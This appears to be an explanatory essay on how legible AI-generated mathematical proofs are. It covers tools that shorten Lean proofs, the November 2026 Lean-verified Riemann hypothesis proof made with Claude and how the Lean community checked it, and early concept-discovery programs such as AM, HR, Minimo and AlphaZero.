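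A larger limitation is that Li and colleagues compare the models with only one human, Heath, whereas Aryal could compare OpenAI's distance from mathlib with mathlib's distance from itself. Another human asked to prove the same propositions might also take a different route from Heath's 27% of the time, or cite twice as much. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models differ from people in general or only from Heath.

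The models have probably also read Euclid, so some of the agreement may come from memory. Opus took a different route in 10% of the propositions with the shortest proofs in Heath and 69% of those with the longest. Li and colleagues suggest that complicated propositions leave more room for alternatives. Longer proofs may also be harder to remember, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

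Li and colleagues think working from foundations may make proofs harder to read, because readers have more connections to track. They did not test this, and one of their examples suggests it is not always true. In Proposition 18 of Book V, if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Heath's proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction from three earlier propositions. The machine's proof shares none of his citations and works from Euclid's definition of equal ratios, under which ma compares with nb (as greater, equal or less) in the same way as mc compares with nd, for all whole numbers m and n.

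In modern notation, an argument from this definition is short. One has to compare m(a + b) with nb. Subtracting mb from both leaves ma and (n − m)b. If n is larger than m, the assumption says that mc and (n − m)d compare in the same way, and adding md to both gives the required comparison for c and d. If n is not larger than m, then m(a + b) is greater than nb and m(c + d) is greater than nd. Many modern readers would find this easier than a proof by contradiction, and it shows why the proposition is true.

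### Shortening machine proofs automatically

After AlphaProof's first results, Jason Rute expected language models to be able to clean up such proofs. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do part of this. The model proposes many shorter versions of a proof, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the model starts again from the shortest that remains. This shortened machine proofs by an average of 87% on a standard set of competition problems, 57% on harder Putnam problems and 49% on four Olympiad solutions. One Putnam proof shrank from 1,097 tokens (words and symbols) to 76.

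Much of the length of these proofs was therefore unnecessary. But a shorter proof is not always more enlightening. Some of the shortened proofs took Lean longer to check, because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brief command to try every case. This is a small version of Jason Gross's hypothetical case-by-case proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The token count also excludes comments and counts a long, descriptive name the same as a short one, so it doesn't reward the model for using either to make a proof easier to read.

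Human proofs can also be shortened. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a searchable collection of about 9,000 strategies for shortening proofs. The model shortened machine-written competition proofs by 70% to 88%, and proofs from four human-written projects by 20% to 34%. The machine-written proofs shrank much more, but the two groups also proved very different kinds of theorem.

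Shortening a proof can also affect whether it keeps working after changes to Lean, which caused problems for AlphaProof's Putnam proof. In a much later release of Lean, 166 of 194 competition proofs shortened by Lu and colleagues still worked, compared with 140 of the originals. On the Putnam problems, however, the originals lasted better.

AI provers differ greatly in how much unnecessary code they write. Bourigault (2026), in *LeanPolish*, used a program that deletes unused material and replaces tactics with shorter ones. One pass removed 19.7% of the tokens from the competition proofs of Goedel-Prover, an open-source system, but 1.3% from AxiomProver's Putnam solutions and at most 0.5% from Aristotle's Olympiad solutions. It removed 0.27% from mathlib, a library that people have reviewed and polished for years, so Aristotle's code is almost as tidy as mathlib by this measure.

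AxiomProver's solutions look tidy by Bourigault's measure but wasteful in Aryal's study, where 67% of their proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them. The results are compatible because most of those claims are used only once, and Bourigault's program deletes only claims that serve no purpose. Whether AxiomProver's code seems bloated depends on whether single-use claims count as waste.

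The newest of these systems, built for a competition, scored 82 out of 100 (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, 2026). The score averages the reduction in proof length, the reduction in the computation needed to check the proof, and the share of required Lean versions that accept it. All the final proofs passed in every required version, so the two reductions average about 73%. The system's instructions forbid it to add separate lemmas outside the proof, although adding them is one of the most useful things a person might do with a long argument. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes a system that extracts pieces of a generated proof as standalone theorems. This is closer to what Bessis wanted, if the pieces are general enough for someone else to need them.

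### What readers could add

None of these counts comes from asking readers whether a proof makes sense. The two experts in the Euclid study read machine proofs closely, but they judged whether the arguments were valid and differed in approach from Heath's, not whether they were clear.

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) developed automatic measures that come closer to what readers care about. Their test measures whether a prose solution to a competition problem avoids unnecessary steps, how much tedious calculation it needs and how accessible its techniques are. It also measures how varied a model's proofs of the same problem are and how well the model can follow a suggested technique. These measures are reasonable stand-ins for clarity at competition level but may work less well for research. For example, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture uses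 techniques that few people know, yet several specialists found it natural.

Participants in the Ramanujan Challenge submitted proofs and listed the tools they had used, and people evaluated the proofs. The data released with *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) include the tools, the human evaluations and the verdicts of several language models. Researchers could use such data to see whether the human evaluations and model verdicts differ more for some tools' proofs than for others.

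Researchers could test legibility directly by giving specialists anonymized human and machine proofs of the same theorems, edited to the same standard. The specialists could guess which proofs came from machines, but it would be more useful to have them explain each proof to a colleague from memory a week later.

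## The Riemann hypothesis proof that exists only in Lean (November 2026)

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important unsolved problem in their subject. Alpöge published only a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Within a day the communities behind Lean and mathlib had certified the proof as correct, although not even Alpöge could fully explain it.

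### What the hypothesis means for the primes

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but about 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a given number, and the Riemann hypothesis limits how wrong that estimate can be.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function is a product of terms 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), one for each prime p. Multiplying out the product gives each fraction 1/nˢ exactly once, because every whole number is a product of primes in only one way. Riemann extended the function to complex values of s. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½, which puts them on the line called the critical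 line.

The link to the primes is clearest in the von Mangoldt function Λ, which GPT-5.4 Pro used for Erdős problem 1196. Adding its values for the numbers up to 10 gives log 2 three times (for 2, 4 and 8), log 3 twice (for 3 and 9), log 5 and log 7, for a total of about 7.8. For large X, the sum up to X is close to X. An exact formula gives the difference as a sum of waves, one for each zero, plus small terms. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows like X^β. When X is a trillion, X^½ is a million and X^¾ is a billion. Every zero with real part β has a mirror image with real part 1 − β, so the errors are smallest if every β is ½.

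Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that the standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, an error of 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 limits the error to about 1.1 million, and similar bounds hold for numbers far too large to check by counting.

AI systems had already made progress on the problem. In August Anthropic reported a new result about the zeros, which Claude found after someone asked it to resolve the hypothesis. On 6 October OpenAI announced a quasi-Riemann result, which rules out zeros whose real part is above some fixed number less than 1. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) mentions Lean versions with 11/12 and 7/8 as that number. Ignoring smaller factors, 7/8 still allows an error of about 32 billion in the estimated number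 of primes up to a trillion. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even a quasi-Riemann result in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, he called Alpöge's result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

### Four pages and 175,187 files

The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). That is at least seven times the size of mathlib. Only one of the files contains comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

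In his four-page note, Alpöge wrote that he had released only the Lean proof because a written version would have been an unreadable mass of slop. He added in a footnote that he had tried to write one and reached more than 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said the figure was a joke and apologized, so a draft of that length probably never existed.

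The note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also describes who did what. Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy setting", and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then suggested many of the crucial steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November.

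Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) lists higher-rank automorphic forms, which are central to the proof, among the gaps in his knowledge.

According to a Quanta Magazine report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), people contributed more to this proof than to the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. When he graduated from Harvard in 2014, Alpöge named the Riemann hypothesis as the problem he dreamed of solving, and he worked with Claude for months. But the account of their collaboration is his own, and Anthropic had gone public only the day before.

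### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four.

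The first question was easier than usual because people had written the formal statement before the proof existed. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In essentials, mathlib's definition reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
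```

The definition covers every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero. The third line excludes the negative even integers and s = 1. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so mathlib assigns it one there. The conclusion is that the real part of s is ½. A number theorist can check this definition in a few minutes without reading the proof.

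Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was among the first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon. ITHome reported that compiling all the files took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

The third question matters because code can contain a theorem with the right name and the wrong content. For example, someone could redefine the zeta function so that it has only the trivial zeros, which the hypothesis excludes. Volunteers put mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the one Alpöge's code proves and found them identical. Sutherland also checked what the proof assumes. In Lean, people can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) points out that this was the status of the Riemann hypothesis until November. Sutherland found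 that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, which most Lean proofs use.

To rule out a kernel bug, people ran the proof through several checkers written independently in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. HeadTopics reports that one checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. A third, lean4lean, reached its computation limit in five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. All the checkers worked on an exported copy of the finished proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

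The Lean community's confidence is therefore well founded, and it does not depend on trusting Claude or Anthropic. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code and the written argument differed in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The Riemann proof does not have this problem because Alpöge released no written argument.

### Which generalized hypothesis the proof covers

Alpöge also claimed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a name that mathematicians use for several statements. The code proves the version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. One of them is

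1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + 1/9ˢ − …

Numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 get a plus sign, and those that leave remainder 3 get a minus sign. The zeros of this function control how evenly the primes divide between the two groups. Up to 100, there are 11 primes in the first group and 13 in the second. Other Dirichlet L-functions do the same for remainders after division by other numbers.

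unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the verified proof covers all Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider families for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures. The joint statement of 21 November certifies only the original hypothesis. The evidence for the generalized version comes from Sutherland's checks, which cover five main theorems.

Alpöge expected a proof of an "extended" hypothesis to follow with more time. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain number fields, the larger systems of numbers that OpenAI's model used to disprove the unit distance conjecture. This proof assumes three theorems from the literature as extra axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check found that the code compiles and uses exactly these three extra axioms, but that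 people still need to check them against the published theorems.

### How the argument seems to work

Alpöge called his argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov's argument addressed a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about equations in arithmetic modulo a prime p, such as y² = x³ + x + 1. The number of solutions to this equation differs from p by at most 2√p, apart from a few exceptional primes. For p = 5 there are eight solutions, a difference of 3, and the limit is about 4.5. The square root corresponds to the exponent ½ in the Riemann hypothesis.

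Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated root at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repetitions, so if every point is a root repeated 50 times, there can be at most 20 points. The method works if each root can be repeated many times while the degree stays low.

A repeated root of a polynomial is also a root of its derivative, so calculus can be used to detect it. Whole numbers have no derivative, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for repetition. They used automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions that include the modular forms in Viazovska's work on sphere packing. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another of a different type. Alpöge's argument uses a long chain of theta lifts, each standing in for repetition. He credits Claude with suggesting that the chain should have about √X lifts when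 the von Mangoldt sum runs up to X, an idea he thought would by itself make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For a sum up to a trillion, the chain would have about a million lifts.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since set out the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, in his reading the proof connects the primes to theta functions and to elliptic curves with extra symmetry. The proof constructs objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large, and these two requirements together lead to the exponent ½.

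Divisibility requirements can conflict with a limit on size. For example, a positive number below a million can be divisible by at most seven different primes, because the product of the first seven is 510,510 and multiplying by the eighth gives more than nine million. If the number must be divisible by the square of each prime, the limit drops to four. Requiring each prime to divide the number more times reduces how many primes are possible, just as requiring more repetition reduced the number of points in Stepanov's argument.

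Arguments like these naturally give upper limits, whereas the Riemann hypothesis limits errors in both directions, but an upper limit can in principle be enough. By a classical theorem, a zero with real part β greater than ½ would make the von Mangoldt sum rise above X and fall below it infinitely often, each time by nearly X^β. A proof that the sum never exceeds X by much more than √X would therefore rule out such a zero. It would also rule out zeros with real part below ½, because each would have a mirror image with real part above ½.

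This account of the proof is preliminary. In the 22 November version of Rubinstein's 265-page draft, several intermediate results still lacked proofs that researchers could readily follow. He also wrote the draft with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, so it isn't an independent human account of what Claude found.

### The same day's fluid results and a human draft

Two other AI-assisted results came out on the same day, and Tao ranked the three by how thoroughly people had digested them. According to Torres's summary of Tao's post, the most digested was a human-readable claimed proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. A readable but incomplete proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes was second, and the Lean-only Riemann proof was third.

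The Navier–Stokes result was by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. In September they had announced blowup in several fluid equations under a smooth outside force, building on ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their 79-page November paper claims that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force at all, which is stronger than the result OpenAI announced in September. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the paper depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released. People could therefore follow the argument before they could fully check it, the reverse of the situation with the Riemann hypothesis proof.

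A human attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis also appeared that day. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft a year earlier than planned. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate and had been reading the draft for months, called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in the proof using various AI models.

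Such reports need checking, but Masullo himself said the draft was not fit for submission and had many imperfections he still needed to fix. He called the imperfections evidence that "a human being has been working through it all along".

Readers can rely on the Lean proof to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Masullo's draft adds little on that question. They may still understand more from the draft than from 17 million lines of Lean, since Masullo can explain why he took each step, even if some of the steps fail. Human proofs can also be long. If Masullo's approach can be completed in anything close to 940 pages, some of the length of Claude's proof may be due to the problem itself.

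### Human foundations and an unread proof

According to the available accounts, the proof builds on human mathematics. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On a first look, Tao saw in it much of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory to automorphic forms. Mosregtoday's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built.

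A proof can rely on human structures and still contain something new. In March Tao had said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. From what readers have mapped so far, the chain of theta lifts looks like a new connection. Hector Pasten said in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics. Understanding the proof is important because people can't use the dictionary until they can read it.

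The proof is much less legible. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several complaints. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Conrad told The New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it.

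Their complaint is especially strong here because, as with Yang–Mills, almost everyone already believed the result. The proof turned many conditional results into theorems, but mathematicians had mainly hoped it would bring ideas they could use elsewhere.

Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge. He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, in which Alpöge had found the right book but had not claimed to be its author. In a blog post that Hindustan Times quotes, he added that mathematicians could now start work on the hypothesis.

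The case for releasing the code at once, rather than waiting for an exposition, depends partly on how quickly others could make sense of it. Specialists began studying it within hours, and volunteers had mapped much of its structure within days. They would have started later if Alpöge had waited until he understood everything. But the early release also left them to do much of the explaining, which mathematicians had objected to when OpenAI released its manuscripts.

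### From 17 million lines to a readable proof

The code's length exaggerates how complicated the proof is. Alpöge wrote on 24 November that the code "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up. A volunteer project, rh-trim, found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools for it, including established theories that were not yet in mathlib. *Calabi-Yau at 50* offers a comparison from the same month, when Claude completed Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in about 14 million lines. People have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, so the size of a Lean file doesn't imply that its argument is alien to human mathematics.

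According to ITHome, rh-trim could cut only about 8% of the proof's lines by deleting unused code, and the reduced version never compiled. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic did far better by having Claude rewrite the proof. On 25 November they published one version of about 300,000 lines, with explanations for readers, and another of about 76,000 lines. The shorter one is less than half the size of Gauss's released code for sphere packing. Both versions prove the same five theorems as the original and have passed several independent checkers.

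Sernau explained that he had unfolded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications and then folded it up again. This exposed repetition across separate files. Some parts needed new arguments. For example, the rewritten proof no longer uses a section related to Vandiver's conjecture, another old question in number theory. Much of the original's length therefore came from roundabout mathematics, which a program that deletes unused code cannot remove.

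A shorter Lean proof is easier to study but is still not an exposition. Rubinstein's draft is one of several attempts to write one. The rh-lean-roadmap project has published a 1,687-page account, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has published one of 1,155 pages. Both link their arguments to the Lean proof, but AI did much of the writing, and by 1 December nobody had completed an independent human review of either. As with Navier–Stokes, readers cannot assume that Lean has checked the written arguments.

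When Sernau released the shorter versions, no mathematician had read either of them in full. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, published on 2 December, says that people, "or, at least, Fields Medalists", were starting to understand the proof. Alpöge has promised to write it up properly. He expects that most of the argument will turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof, because he thinks the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy".

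On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis, another of its prize problems, as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A set of Lean files on a personal website presumably doesn't qualify, so someone will have to write a paper before anyone can claim the prize.

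## Whether the likeness comes from human training data

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relies on automorphic forms, which number theorists have written about for decades, and Claude presumably learned from much of that writing. It may have used automorphic forms because people do, on a question that a person chose, or any able reasoner studying the primes may eventually arrive at them.

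Any machine result that is continuous with human mathematics could owe that likeness to the subject itself or to human training data. If the subject is responsible, systems that have never seen human mathematics should arrive at the same concepts, and so should systems that have nothing else in common. If the likeness is inherited from training data, it should fade as designers remove human material and be weakest on topics that people have written little about. Both explanations can be partly true, and the balance can differ from one result to another. GPT-5's ten Erdős "solutions" were entirely inherited, since they turned out to be published proofs.

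### Sorting the systems by what people gave them

| System | Human mathematics it received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Rules and symmetries of the problem, but no human solutions or writing | Tables of coefficients |
| FunSearch | A language model trained on human code, and a short starting function | Short programs with recognizable symmetries |
| AlphaProof | A pre-trained language model and 80 million statements derived from human problems | Familiar arguments in strange code |
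| GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's unit distance model and Claude | Much of the mathematical literature, presumably | Proofs built from established theories |

The results look more like human mathematics further down the table, as we would expect if the likeness were inherited from training data. But the systems further down are also more capable and worked on harder problems, so the order could have other causes. AlphaTensor also had little room to use unfamiliar concepts, because its moves could contain only lists of coefficients. Legibility doesn't follow the same order. Claude had more human mathematics to draw on than most of the other systems, but its Riemann proof was among the hardest to read.

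People chose nearly all the questions, so the statements would look human whether the likeness comes from training data or from mathematics itself. The evidence has to come from the proofs and the concepts in them. AlphaTensor's rediscovery of Strassen's scheme is only weak evidence that mathematics itself produces the likeness, because there was essentially one such scheme to find, and most of mathematics allows more than one good answer.

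Agreement between language models is also weak evidence. The repeat runs on Erdős problem 1196 mostly produced similar arguments, but they all came from the same model and so shared the same training.

Programs that form their own concepts, or learn without human examples, provide a better test.

### AM and the rules it started with

Douglas Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program that developed new mathematical concepts. AM started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as deleting an element or testing whether two things are equal, and none about numbers or proof. Lenat also gave it 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to explore and building new concepts from old ones. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons in its favour, and repeatedly carried out the one with the best reasons.

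AM went from sets to numbers, multiplication, divisors and primes, and conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way. Lenat explained how two heuristics could lead to the primes. The first is to study the inverse of an interesting operation, which leads from multiplication to divisors. The second is to look at whatever gives an extreme result, which leads to the primes because they have the fewest divisors of any numbers except 1.

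The opposite extreme leads to numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), and no smaller number has more than four. AM defined these numbers too, and found a pattern in how they factor into primes. Lenat had never heard of them and worked out a small theory of them, then learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had introduced them in 1915 as highly composite numbers.

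This is the best evidence from AM that mathematics itself leads to particular ideas. *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat's own assessment, explains that if he had known about a concept beforehand, he might unconsciously have written heuristics that led to it. He could not have done that for highly composite numbers, because he did not know about them. He added in a draft passage that he had disliked AM spending so much time on them, because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable.

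The heuristics were still human. Lenat had collected them from the practice of mathematicians and called them "compiled hindsight". One was to look at extreme cases. Ramanujan did this too, which could explain why he and AM arrived at the same numbers.

AM defined about 200 concepts. Lenat judged that a mathematician might at least have considered about 130 of them. About two dozen were significant. He called another 60 or 70 "real losers". One of these tests whether its first two inputs are equal and puts the answer into a third set, so that {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} produce {False, 5, 6}. Even when a user told AM that sets were more interesting than numbers, it never reached infinite sets, which are central to human set theory.

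Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider problem in AI research. They argued that researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, and they called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Readers can't tell how much of a program's result its designer supplied unless they know which parts of the program produced it.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) looks more closely at how AM got from sets to numbers. AM had found very few examples of equal lists, so it loosened equality to "has the same length as". A heuristic called CANONIZE then made lists of the same length identical by replacing every element with the symbol T, so (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both became (T, T, T). Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers". Restricting AM's existing operations to them produced arithmetic. For instance, joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives five Ts, or 2 + 3 = 5.

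Haase found that AM used CANONIZE only for this step. The heuristic could recognize only a few simple ways of grouping lists, and it could not work on the concepts it produced. He also argued that Lenat himself connected the rows of Ts with the general idea of number by naming them. Because CANONIZE worked only for this step, the most important one, it looks a lot like a human contribution to the discovery, even if Lenat intended it to be general.

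The programming language may also have helped AM. Lenat later suggested that AM had done well because its concepts were short functions in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that small changes to a meaningful function often give another meaningful function. If so, AM inherited something from the notation as well as from the heuristics.

### HR and the refactorable numbers

In the late 1990s Simon Colton developed HR, a program that also built concepts by combining simpler ones. Starting from the axioms of group theory, it arrived at standard notions such as Abelian groups, in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. When Colton first tried it on whole numbers, it produced a sequence that begins 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24. Each number in the sequence is divisible by the number of divisors it has. For example, 9 has three divisors and is divisible by three.

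Colton found the sequence interesting before he knew its definition. It was missing from the main online encyclopedia of integer sequences, so he named its members refactorable numbers and published them as a machine invention. In March 1999 Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper told him they had defined the same numbers in a 1990 paper, as tau numbers. Colton accepted that HR had reinvented them and took the coincidence as further evidence that the concept was interesting.

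Other people took up refactorable numbers. Colton had conjectured that there are at least half as many refactorable numbers as primes up to any given limit. Zelinsky (2002), in *Tau Numbers*, proved this for all sufficiently large limits.

HR's concept is therefore continuous with human mathematics at every step, even though nobody gave the program the definition. The definition is only a few words long once one has the notion of a divisor, so two mathematicians and a program that start from divisors and try short combinations are quite likely to arrive at it. The same applies to a later HR function, which counts the ways to write a number as a × b with a dividing b. The numbers at which this function reaches a new high are the squares of the highly composite numbers.

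People also selected the successes. HR produced many sequences that were not in the encyclopedia, but Colton found most of them to be of no great interest and initially submitted seven. The published sequences resemble human mathematics partly because of his taste.

How HR reached some familiar concepts is more informative. It defined even numbers as those of the form m + m, as a person might, but powers of two as numbers with no odd divisors except 1. AM defined pairs of primes that differ by 2 using cases where two primes add up to a third. One of the two must be 2, so the other differs from the sum by 2. If the programs had copied human definitions, they would probably have arrived at more usual ones. Reaching the same concepts by unusual routes is some evidence that the concepts belong to the subject, at least when they are this simple.

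### Minimo's conjectures

AM and HR relied on rules that people wrote. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) replaced those rules with learning. Its system, Minimo, starts with a set of axioms and a randomly initialized language model that has not been trained on any text. The same model proposes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs. A filter allows only grammatical statements, since an untrained model would otherwise produce gibberish.

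Minimo is trained to propose conjectures that it can prove only with difficulty. At first it proves only 10% to 20% of them, but it can also learn from failed attempts. While trying to prove 2 + 1 = 0, for instance, it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as the original goal and trains on the proof. Without this method, Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo separately on logic, arithmetic and group theory, for five rounds of 200 conjectures each. They then tested it on human-chosen theorems, 35 from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 from the Natural Number Game, which Kevin Buzzard created to teach Lean. Minimo had not seen these theorems, but it proved more of them as training went on. After the last round, it could prove that adding 1 to n before adding m gives the same result as adding 1 afterwards, which requires induction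 on the right variable.

Learning to prove human theorems therefore doesn't require human proofs, at least for theorems close to the axioms. Minimo's own conjectures are another matter. In group theory, the one with the longest proof in the final round was

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Here multiplying by e changes nothing, so both sides of the conclusion equal e, and the statement is a complicated way of writing something trivial. Its proof took nine steps, whereas the longest proof in the first round took four.

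Neither explanation predicts this outcome very well, because Minimo cannot build a theory. It cannot add definitions or reuse theorems it has proved, so the easiest way to make a conjecture harder is to make it longer. Poesia and colleagues regard this as a crucial limitation and suggest that future systems will need some notion of what is useful or interesting. Minimo is trained to produce difficult conjectures, which may not be worth proving.

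### Chess without human games

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and became much stronger than any person. Human players use concepts such as king safety, so researchers could check whether AlphaZero had acquired them.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how researchers looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They calculated each concept's value in many positions, then tried to predict that value from the numbers inside the network. After AlphaZero was trained, they could predict many concepts accurately. These concepts became predictable during roughly the same period of training in which AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed quickly. The researchers also examined the network's internal activity without choosing a concept first, and found several patterns that people could interpret.

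AlphaZero is the clearest case of a system reaching human concepts without human examples, because its training didn't reward it for thinking or playing like a person. Its designers gave it the rules of chess, which seem to have been enough. However, being able to predict a concept from the network is weaker evidence than showing that the network uses it. Searching for known concepts, such as king safety, also can't reveal concepts that no person has named.

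*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched for concepts of that kind. A mathematical comparison showed that AlphaZero's games contained features missing from human games. The researchers then extracted candidate concepts from the network without using human labels, and used AlphaZero's training history to collect complex positions that illustrated them. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these positions, and their performance improved.

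AlphaZero therefore had useful concepts that people had not found in centuries of play, and experts could learn at least some of them. In the terms used for mathematics, those concepts were new but legible to specialists. The evidence comes from only four players, though, and they are among the people best able to learn a new idea about chess. The researchers also found only some of AlphaZero's concepts, and the others may be harder to teach. A grandmaster can also learn to choose the right move for different reasons than AlphaZero's, particularly since one plan can combine several concepts.

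### What carries over to mathematics

AlphaZero shared many chess concepts with people, which weakens the claim that familiar concepts must come from human data. But it also had concepts of its own, so the results count against the strongest version of the opposite claim, that all able reasoners who study a subject arrive at exactly the same ideas.

Chess has a fixed starting position and rules that determine who wins. Human players and AlphaZero therefore pursued the same goal, so it isn't surprising that they found some of the same means useful. Poesia and colleagues point out that the rules of mathematics determine whether a proof is correct but not which statement to work on. A system that chose its own mathematical questions would not share such a goal with people.

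In one respect, an AI's concepts should be easier for people to learn in mathematics than in chess. A chess concept inside AlphaZero is a pattern of numbers, so people have to learn it from examples. A concept in a Lean proof has a written definition, or at least a written argument that people can study until they find it. But this helps little when the writing runs to millions of lines, as it does in the Riemann proof.

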